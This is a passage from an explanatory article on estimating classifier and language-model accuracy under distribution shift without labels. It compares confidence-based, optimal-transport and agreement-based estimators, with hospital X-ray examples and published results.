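| Living-17, new subtypes | 21.1 | 18.0 | 14.5 |
| Tissue slides (WILDS) | 7.6 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Wildlife cameras (WILDS) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| House numbers, model trained on MNIST | 61.4 | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| PACS | 55.4 | 46.0 | 26.2 |

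The check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30% across all the tasks. The largest reduction was for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of house numbers, which look very different. ATC's estimate was off by 50 points there, too far to be useful, and the check reduced the error to 16 points.

The gains were much smaller for new subtypes, as the results of Su and colleagues would suggest. Roschewitz and Glocker trained their BREEDS models from random weights, and such networks tend to place new subtypes among the familiar ones. Pretraining might help, but testing this on BREEDS with a network pretrained on ImageNet would not be fair, because the network would already have seen the "new" subtypes.

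The check made ATC worse on the wildlife camera images because the held-out set lacked some of the animals, so the distance limits did not represent the source data properly. The authors also warn that the check may reject far too many images under an extreme shift such as PACS. They accept this because underestimating accuracy, unlike overestimating it, would prompt someone to examine the model.

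The check needs the training features as well as a threshold. Hospital A would have to share those features or run the check on features sent from hospital B. With at most 50,000 stored images, the check took about five minutes for one ImageNet model.

### Known class proportions

If a model diagnoses pneumonia in 80% of patients when only 50% have it, at least 30% of its predictions are wrong, however confident it is. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, call this mismatch pseudo-label shift. They found that AC's estimation error on corrupted CIFAR images grew with it. Measuring the mismatch exactly requires the true class proportions in the target data, so they assume these match the source proportions.

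Confidence optimal transport (COT) assigns a label to every target image, with each class appearing as often as it does in the source data. It chooses the labels that maximize the model's average probability for them, and reports one minus that average as the estimated error rate. Average confidence (AC) does the same calculation without the restriction on class proportions, so every image gets its predicted label. COT's error estimate can therefore never be lower than AC's.

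Suppose half of hospital A's patients have pneumonia, and the model gives ten X-rays from hospital B the probabilities in the table. The model classifies eight of them as pneumonia. To match hospital A's rate of five in ten, COT relabels the three of those eight with the lowest probability of pneumonia as healthy.

| Probability of pneumonia | Images | Model's prediction | Label from COT | Cost per image |
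|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 3 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 2 | Pneumonia | Healthy | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 1 | Pneumonia | Healthy | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 1 | Healthy | Healthy | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | Healthy | Healthy | 0.05 |

The costs add up to 2.85, so COT estimates an error of 28.5%, while AC estimates 12.5%. If half of these ten patients do have pneumonia, the true error is at least 30%, and COT's estimate is much closer.

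Now suppose hospital B is a chest clinic where eight of the ten patients have pneumonia, and the model is right about all ten. The true error is zero, but COT estimates 28.5% because it compares the predictions with hospital A's labels, half of which are healthy. Label shift can also keep COT from detecting mistakes. If the model predicts pneumonia for half the patients when 80% have it, its predictions match hospital A's proportions, and COT gives the same estimate as AC even though at least 30% of the predictions are wrong.

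Lu and colleagues prove that when the class proportions stay the same, COT's error estimate is at least half the pseudo-label shift. In the first version of the example, that guarantees an estimate of at least 15%. When the class proportions do change, the guarantee weakens by the full size of the change:

COT error estimate ≥ ½ × pseudo-label shift − label shift.

Both shifts here are the share of labels that would have to change to make the two sets of proportions match.

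COT can be too pessimistic even without any shift. In the earlier example with the shadows, the model was perfectly calibrated at the source clinic and had an error of 20%. It predicted pneumonia for 60% of patients, but only 50% had it. COT has to relabel a tenth of the images, which adds 5 percentage points to its estimate. It therefore estimates an error of 25% on the same data where AC is exact.

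A second version, COTT, corrects this by adding a threshold, much as ATC does for AC. It sets the threshold so that the share of source images with a cost at or above it equals the source error rate. The estimated target error is then the share of target images with a cost at or above that threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, three of the ten X-rays would exceed it and the estimated error would be 30%.

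### How well transport works

The table gives estimation errors from Lu and colleagues, in percentage points after temperature scaling. ATC uses entropy. (Their results for new subtypes in Entity-13 and Living-17 are identical for seven of the eight methods, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves both out.)

| Target data | AC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
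| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 27.6 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tissue slides (WILDS) | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews (WILDS) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments (WILDS) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COTT had the lowest error in five of the eight rows. Its results on new subtypes are impressive, because those shifts were the hardest for every estimator that uses confidence alone. New subtypes can push predictions towards particular wrong classes, such as "cat" for an unfamiliar big cat. That distorts the class totals, and COTT can detect the distortion even when confidence stays high.

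The BREEDS tasks suit COTT, though, because the source and target have the same class proportions. On the online comments, where the proportions differ, COTT overestimated the model's error and did worse than AC. Lu and colleagues also resampled some of the targets to create mild label shifts. COTT still had the lowest estimation error on new subtypes, but on CIFAR-10's corruptions its estimation error rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, above ATC's 3.1.

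The paper's claim that COT and COTT avoid severe underestimates of the error is too strong for COT. COT was still off by 15 to 18 points on new subtypes, and in Rosenfeld and Garg's larger test it was too optimistic about as often as ATC.

Roschewitz and Glocker compared COT with their distance check and found that the check did as well or better on 10 of 13 tasks. COT did best on PACS, with an error of 12.6 points against 26.2 for the check. On ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild, COT was off by 5.7 points and plain ATC by only 1.9. COT was also slow, because finding the best assignment takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images. One estimate for an ImageNet model took almost an hour, even with the images split into batches. With two classes, sorting the images by probability is enough, which is faster.

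Hospital B may well know from its admission records how many of its patients have pneumonia, even if it doesn't know which X-rays belong to them. It could then use its own proportions instead of hospital A's, which would remove the assumption that causes most of COT's failures.

### A second model

The two-model disagreement method, a baseline in the earlier benchmarks, adds the predictions of a second model. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues studied it in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), using models that differ only in their random seed. The second model is not trained to disagree with the first, unlike the critic in Rosenfeld and Garg's bound.

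There is no obvious reason why disagreement should equal error. If two models sort X-rays into two classes and each misclassifies 10% of them, they disagree whenever exactly one model is wrong. That happens on 18% of the X-rays if their mistakes are unrelated, and never if their mistakes are the same. The disagreement rate matches the error rate only if the models share some mistakes but not all.

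Jiang and colleagues showed that a form of calibration produces this match. Imagine training a very large number of models with different seeds, and take all the X-rays that a share p of them call pneumonia. The models are calibrated as a group if a share p of those patients really have pneumonia. A randomly chosen model is then wrong in two ways. It calls a healthy patient a pneumonia case with probability p(1 − p), and misses a pneumonia case with probability (1 − p)p, so

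error = 2p(1 − p).

Two randomly chosen models disagree when one predicts pneumonia and the other predicts healthy, which also happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all the images, the expected error therefore equals the expected disagreement.

This calibration has to hold on the target, and a hospital can't check that without labels. Suppose 90% of the models call a group of images pneumonia, but only 70% of those patients have it. Two of the models would disagree on 18% of the images, but the error would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. Zang and colleagues point out that such a gap is likely under shift because the two models have the same training data, architecture and training procedure, so an unfamiliar image tends to mislead both in the same way.

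The test results are mixed. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, disagreement was off by 5.2 points on tissue slides, less than any other method. On Amazon reviews it was off by 17.0 points, while every other method was within 3. On new subtypes in Nonliving-26 it was off by 23.4 points, better than AC but much worse than ATC.

Roschewitz and Glocker also added their distance check to the disagreement method, counting a prediction as right only if the two models agree and the image is close enough to the training data. This lowered the error on all 12 datasets they tested, by a median of 13%, although the difference on the wildlife cameras could be due to chance. The best single-model method still had lower error on every dataset, so someone who already has one trained model seems to have little reason to train another just to use this method.

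*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek and colleagues, 2022) uses the agreement between models to estimate their accuracy on the target. When many models are plotted by source and target accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line, but finding that line normally requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracies fall on a line, the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict target accuracy from source accuracy.

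Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of hospital A's images and 60% of hospital B's, and another pair agrees on 90% and 75%. The line through these two points rises by 1.5 points at B for every point at A. A model that is 88% accurate at A should then be 72% accurate at B. (The actual method uses many pairs and first rescales the percentages, which makes the relationship straighter.)

This method no longer requires disagreement to equal error. The prediction can still be right if every pair of models agrees too often, as long as the points stay on the same line. But the method does require accuracy itself to follow a line under the shift in question, and it needs a set of models varied enough to show where that line is. A weak linear relationship in the agreement rates is a useful warning that the method won't work. Roschewitz and Glocker object that it takes dozens of models, which rules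 it out for a hospital that has bought a single finished product.

### Scores that rank datasets

Some recent methods predict only which datasets a model will do better on. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, propose a score for this that uses all the model's probabilities. They raise each probability to the fourth power, average over all images and classes, and take the fourth root. With three classes, a completely certain prediction scores 0.76 and an even split scores 0.33. They prove that the score falls as a generalized form of entropy rises, which makes it similar to the difference of average entropy.

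MaNo's contribution is a new way to turn logits into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which magnifies any error in it. When the model's predictions are fairly uncertain on average, MaNo replaces the exponential e^q with 1 + q + q²/2, which grows more slowly. For the X-ray with scores of 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.59.

The approximation can give negative logits too much weight. A class with a score of −4 gets the same weight as one with a score of 2, even though the lower score should mean a much lower probability. The rule for when to use the approximation is also questionable. Xie and colleagues intend it for poorly calibrated models, but the rule measures how far the predictions are from an even split, so a model that is confidently wrong on new data would keep the ordinary softmax.

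Xie and colleagues report that MaNo outperformed 11 other methods on 12 benchmarks. However, they judge each method by how well a straight line fits the relationship between its score and true accuracy, not by its estimation error. An estimator that was always 20 points too high would have a perfect linear fit. Lu and colleagues measured both linear fit and estimation error for a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. AC and ATC had similar linear fits, with R² values of 0.83 and 0.88, but AC's estimation error was more than twice ATC's.

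A hospital with several unlabelled datasets could use a ranking score to decide which one to examine first. To convert the score into an accuracy estimate, the hospital would have to fit a line on labelled shifts, and as with DoC, the new shift might follow a different line.

### A comparison on radar data

Zang and colleagues compared AC, DoC and ATC with two transport estimators in 2026, using radar recordings of the sea. Their estimators, which they call POT and TPOT, have the same formulas as COT and COTT. The radar's detector has to distinguish objects, such as steel buoys and cargo ships, from clutter, the echo from the waves. Clutter changes with the weather, and labels for the echoes are rarely available in time.

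The experiment used 71 recordings, made hourly over three days in seas of varying roughness. Eight detectors were each trained on a single recording and tested on the other 70. In the simplest version, the detector only decides whether an object is present. In the others, it also identifies the object as one of up to four types, one of which is simulated.

The table gives estimation errors in percentage points. Zang and colleagues grouped the tests by the detector's true error rate, averaged the estimation errors within each group, and then averaged the group results. Severe failures therefore count as much as mild ones even if they are rarer, so these figures can't be compared with the ordinary averages in the other tables.

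| Estimator | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 32.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| DoC | 31.5 | 32.5 | 33.7 | 35.1 |
| ATC, confidence | 27.1 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| ATC, entropy | 27.1 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| COT (as POT) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| COTT (as TPOT) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

With two classes, the two versions of ATC have the same error, as Maaz and colleagues proved. ATC improved on average confidence (AC) by only 5 to 8 points, and both missed most of the drop in accuracy when a detector failed badly. The transport estimators were far more accurate at every number of classes.

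Part of the reason is that the task suits them. When rough water makes a detector mistake clutter for objects, it reports far too many objects, and a method that uses the usual proportions of objects and clutter can detect the error. Zang and colleagues assume that those proportions hardly change between recordings. The comparison therefore shows how much the proportions help when they are correct, but gives little evidence about a busy shipping lane where the number of ships varies.

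Zang and colleagues acknowledge that COT can miss errors that balance out, even with the correct class proportions. If buoys and cargo ships were equally common and a detector mistook every buoy for a ship and every ship for a buoy, the predicted class totals would still be correct, and COT would give the same estimate as AC.

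## Using the estimators on language models

Researchers designed AC, DoC and ATC for classifiers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. To estimate its accuracy on new questions with these methods, one first has to define its confidence in an answer.

For a language model, the source distribution is in practice any set of questions on which someone has already graded the model's answers, because nobody holds out a labelled sample of the huge amounts of mixed text it trains on. Suppose hospital A has checked a model's answers to 2,000 questions about its radiology reports, and hospital B wants to use the same model on its own reports. Hospital A's graded questions are then the source.

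### Substitutes for confidence

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case, because the options work like classes. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) divides the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all options. If the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the rest to other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67. All three estimators can use this score.

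For a free-text answer, one can use the product of the token probabilities as the confidence, but it shrinks quickly with length. With a probability of 0.95 per token, a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36 and a 60-token answer 0.05. The average of these products is not a sensible accuracy estimate, so AC doesn't apply. DoC needs a fitted line, as it does with entropy. ATC needs only a ranking, so it can use the product directly. But if hospital B's questions need longer answers, more of them will fall below A's threshold even if the model is just as accurate. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this effect.

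A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with closed models whose token probabilities aren't available, but many answers get the same number. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 to half of all examples across 12 datasets. Suppose 20% of hospital A's answers are below 0.9, 50% are at exactly 0.9 and 30% are above it, and the model is 70% accurate. ATC estimates 80% accuracy if the ties count as above the threshold and 30% if they count as below, so it is wrong even on the source.

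Shrivastava and colleagues get finer scores by repeatedly asking the model which of two questions it is more confident about, then turning its choices into ratings like those of chess players. For the five models they tested, these ratings separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. However, with Elo ratings, each comparison adds as many points to one question as it takes from the other, so the average rating is the same for an easy dataset as for a hard one. To use a threshold from hospital A at hospital B, one would have to compare questions from the two hospitals with each other.

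Finally, confidence can be measured by asking the model the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. The average agreement can serve as an accuracy estimate, much as in the two-model disagreement method, but using repeated samples from one model. With three extra answers, the score has only four possible values, so ties are again a problem for ATC.

| Measure | AC | DoC | ATC | Labelled source set for DoC and ATC |
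|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Graded multiple-choice questions with similar options |
| Probability of a whole answer | No | With a fitted line | Yes | Graded free-text answers of similar length (several datasets for DoC) |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, with many ties | Graded answers, with the same wording of the request for confidence |
| Agreement among answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with many ties | Graded answers, with the same number of samples and the same sampling settings |

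### Early tests

Fu and colleagues tested four LLaMA and OPT models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model a few solved examples before each question and estimated its accuracy on datasets whose labels they had set aside. The datasets came from three collections. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. The other two, one multiple-choice and one free-text, came from the CrossFit benchmark.

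The table gives estimation errors in percentage points for the multiple-choice collections. "Guess the average" uses the model's average accuracy on the other datasets as the prediction. The meta-model is an XGBoost regression that predicts the model's accuracy on a dataset from the distribution of the model's confidences on that dataset.

| Model and collection | True accuracy | Guess the average | AC | AC, scaled | ATC | Meta-model |
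|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, MMLU | 26.7 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 24.5 | 3.8 |
| OPT-13B, MMLU | 26.8 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 24.7 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 31.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 45.5 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| OPT-6.7B, CrossFit | 33.2 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 37.6 | 2.6 |
| OPT-13B, CrossFit | 33.7 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 29.4 | 2.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, CrossFit | 39.0 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 34.7 | 5.2 |
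| LLaMA-13B, CrossFit | 50.3 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 11.5 |

ATC performed very poorly. On MMLU, always predicting 50% accuracy would have been slightly better than using ATC for three of the four models. On free-text questions, ATC's error was 30 to 32 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the best meta-models.

Part of the reason is that they fitted a threshold on each labelled dataset separately and averaged the resulting estimates. If confidences had been distributed the same way in every dataset, each threshold would have reproduced the accuracy of its own dataset, and the average would have matched the "guess the average" column. The much larger errors suggest that confidence varied between datasets for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The models were also weak. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and the OPT models scored barely above that, so there was little knowledge for their confidence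 to reflect.

Fu and colleagues also measured how well labelling a few target questions predicts a model's accuracy. On MMLU, grading 32 answers gave an estimation error of about 6 points, similar to AC's. On the CrossFit questions, grading 128 answers from an OPT model reduced the error to 2.8 points. Hospital B might be able to grade that many answers in an afternoon.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2, OPT and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned for one task, which makes it closer to an ordinary classifier. In the SQuAD tasks, the model answers a question by marking the start and end of a passage. In MNLI and SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives errors as a percentage of the true score, so 5% means 4 points if the true accuracy is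 80%.

| Source and target | AC | DoC | ATC | Agreement-on-the-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD to Reddit | 30.9 | 9.2 | 19.1 | 3.6 |
| SQuAD to Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 7.3 | 24.4 | 3.6 |
| SQuAD to New York Times | 26.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD to new Wikipedia articles | 26.0 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| MNLI to other genres | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 0.6 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 3.8 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

DoC did far better than AC on the SQuAD shifts, so most of the miscalibration was probably already present on the source data. ATC's 12% error on MNLI's other genres is strange, because accuracy hardly changed there and ATC should have predicted roughly the source accuracy.

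Agreement-on-the-line, which fits a line to agreement rates between models, had the lowest error on four of the six shifts, counting MNLI's other genres, where it was within a rounding error of the lowest. But on SQuAD it predicted the F1 score while the confidence methods predicted exact matches, so those errors aren't strictly comparable. It also failed on models used without fine-tuning, which is how most people now use language models.

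### ATC on newer open models

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) ran ATC on nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS 20B. The models solved problems from ten maths and science benchmarks, writing out their reasoning before the final answer. The researchers set ATC's threshold on one to four graded benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the others, trying every such combination with 17 different scores.

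The table gives median estimation errors in percentage points for some of the scores. The last two columns are each for a single source set. GSM8K has easy school problems and OlympiadBench has very hard ones, while MATH and SciBench are in between.

| Score for the whole answer | All source sets | GSM8K and OlympiadBench | MATH and SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy at any token | 8 | 9 | 8 |
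| Total log-probability | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Lowest token probability | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean entropy | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| Average log-probability per token | 17 | 15 | 22 |
| Length-normalised probability | 20 | 24 | 16 |

An error of 8 points is much smaller than ATC's errors in 2023. It is small enough to tell an easy benchmark from a hard one, though not to choose between two models of similar accuracy.

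Total log-probability worked much better as a confidence score than average log-probability per token, perhaps because these models write more on problems they fail to solve. If so, length helps predict errors here, but a threshold that depends on length could easily fail on a task where good answers are long.

The last two rows of the table can't both be right. Length-normalised probability is e raised to the average log-probability, so both scores rank answers in the same order, and Maaz and colleagues proved that ATC then gives the same estimate. The rows may differ because of how the code handles the direction of a score.

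Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained a small classifier on several entropy statistics and averaged its predicted probabilities that the answers were correct. Its median error over all source sets was 13 points, worse than the best versions of ATC, but it matched them at 9 points when trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. When the source contained only hard benchmarks, the training data had too few correct answers for the classifier to identify correct answers on other benchmarks. Averaged over many configurations of such classifiers, training on one benchmark gave median errors of 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, and training on four gave 6 to 16.

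The classifier could give good estimates for a whole benchmark even when it could barely tell whether a single answer was right. Its ability to separate right from wrong answers explained less than 10% of the variation in the error of its benchmark estimates. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel, as with ATC's false corrects and false incorrects.

They then tried the approach on ordinary chat requests, where another model graded each reply from 1 to 10. ATC can't be used there because replies aren't simply right or wrong. A regression on entropy statistics and token probabilities tracked the grades closely across types of request for four of the nine models (correlations of 0.79 to 0.91), but not reliably for the other five. For one of the four, Phi-3.5-Mini, total log-probability was almost unrelated to the grades, although it had been one of the best scores for maths.

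No published test seems to apply ATC to the leading closed models. The nearest evidence is about the quality of the confidences themselves.

*Operadic consistency* (2026) reports a smaller error, 3.0 points on average. It predicts a model's accuracy from how consistently the model answers multi-step questions, using a line fitted to eleven other models' graded answers to the same questions. Anyone who has those grades can grade the new model too, so this method doesn't help hospital B.

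### How good stated confidences are

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 200 new multiple-choice questions. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right. The benchmark scores these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% scores 0.1875.

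Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, with an accuracy of 55% and an ECE of 34 points. The best two scored 0.103.

The Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't directly show which models suit AC. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the random baseline and Claude Opus 4.1 did not, yet Opus 4.5 had the larger ECE (14.1 points against 12.4).

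More important for DoC, the calibration gap depended on the type of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Applying the gap measured on the puzzles to the unanswerable questions would make DoC's accuracy estimate far too low. A threshold set on the puzzles would also be unreliable there, because the same stated confidence corresponds to a different chance of being right.

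Using the estimators also requires a rule for refusals. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 19% of the questions, often citing copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Without the refusals, the accuracy estimate would cover only the questions that the model answered.

Small models are much worse at stating their confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated confidences 60 to 78 points above accuracy, so AC would overestimate accuracy by the same amount. Token probabilities were 25 to 60 points lower than the stated confidences, so they would give a better estimate, though still a poor one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of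 the time. If 90% of answers share the top score, no ATC threshold can match a source accuracy of 60%.

Stated confidence also ranks answers better on some datasets than on others. On biomedical questions, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.68 for token log-probability. On DROP, which requires arithmetic on facts from a text, the figures were 0.54 and 0.63. A separately trained scorer reached 0.78 and 0.76 on the two datasets, neither of which was in its training data. However, *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that trained scorers that estimate difficulty from the question alone did worse than token log-probability once the questions changed.

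In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a trained scorer of this kind to recalibrate a model's confidence on ungraded target questions. They fit the scorer's predictions with a curve that never decreases as the model's confidence rises. This fit preserves the average, so AC on those questions would equal the scorer's mean prediction. That estimate would be right only if the scorer's errors averaged out on the target.

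### Changing the prompt

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer separated correct from incorrect answers well (AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, respectively) and was well calibrated (ECEs of 3 and 5 points), so AC would have been within 5 points of the true accuracy for both models.

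Asking for the confidence in a separate step changed the result. DeepSeek's mean confidence was then 77.6% and its accuracy was 90.9%, so AC would have underestimated accuracy by 13 points. Meyer and colleagues then reworded the confidence request without changing its meaning, and kept the answers fixed. Individual confidences moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and for 4 to 9% of answers the confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8.

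If all the confidences that cross the threshold do so in the same direction, ATC's estimate changes by up to 9 points even though no answer changes. Hospital B should therefore use exactly the wording that hospital A used to set the threshold. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' confidences are steadier when the wording changes, but keeping the prompt fixed takes no extra work, even for those models.

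### Repeated answers with the same mistake

Meyer and colleagues also asked each question three more times. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, and two of Sonnet's eight, were the same every time. A threshold on agreement would count all of these as correct unless it rejected every unanimous answer. If hospital B asks about a subject where the model has more such misconceptions, accuracy will fall while agreement stays high. Image classifiers had the same problem with new subtypes.

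Larger tests also found that repetition is only a weak guide to correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve settings, but never above 0.6. The relation between agreement and token probability may also change between datasets. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method that combined the two did worse than raw token probabilities when it was calibrated on different maths datasets.

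The grades can also be wrong. Meyer and colleagues first graded the trivia answers by matching them against a list of accepted answers, which gave DeepSeek an accuracy of 86%. Checking the answers marked wrong by hand and dropping one disputed question raised its accuracy to 90.9%. With the uncorrected grades, ATC would put 14% of the source answers below its threshold instead of 9%, and would underestimate accuracy by about 5 points even on new questions of the same kind.
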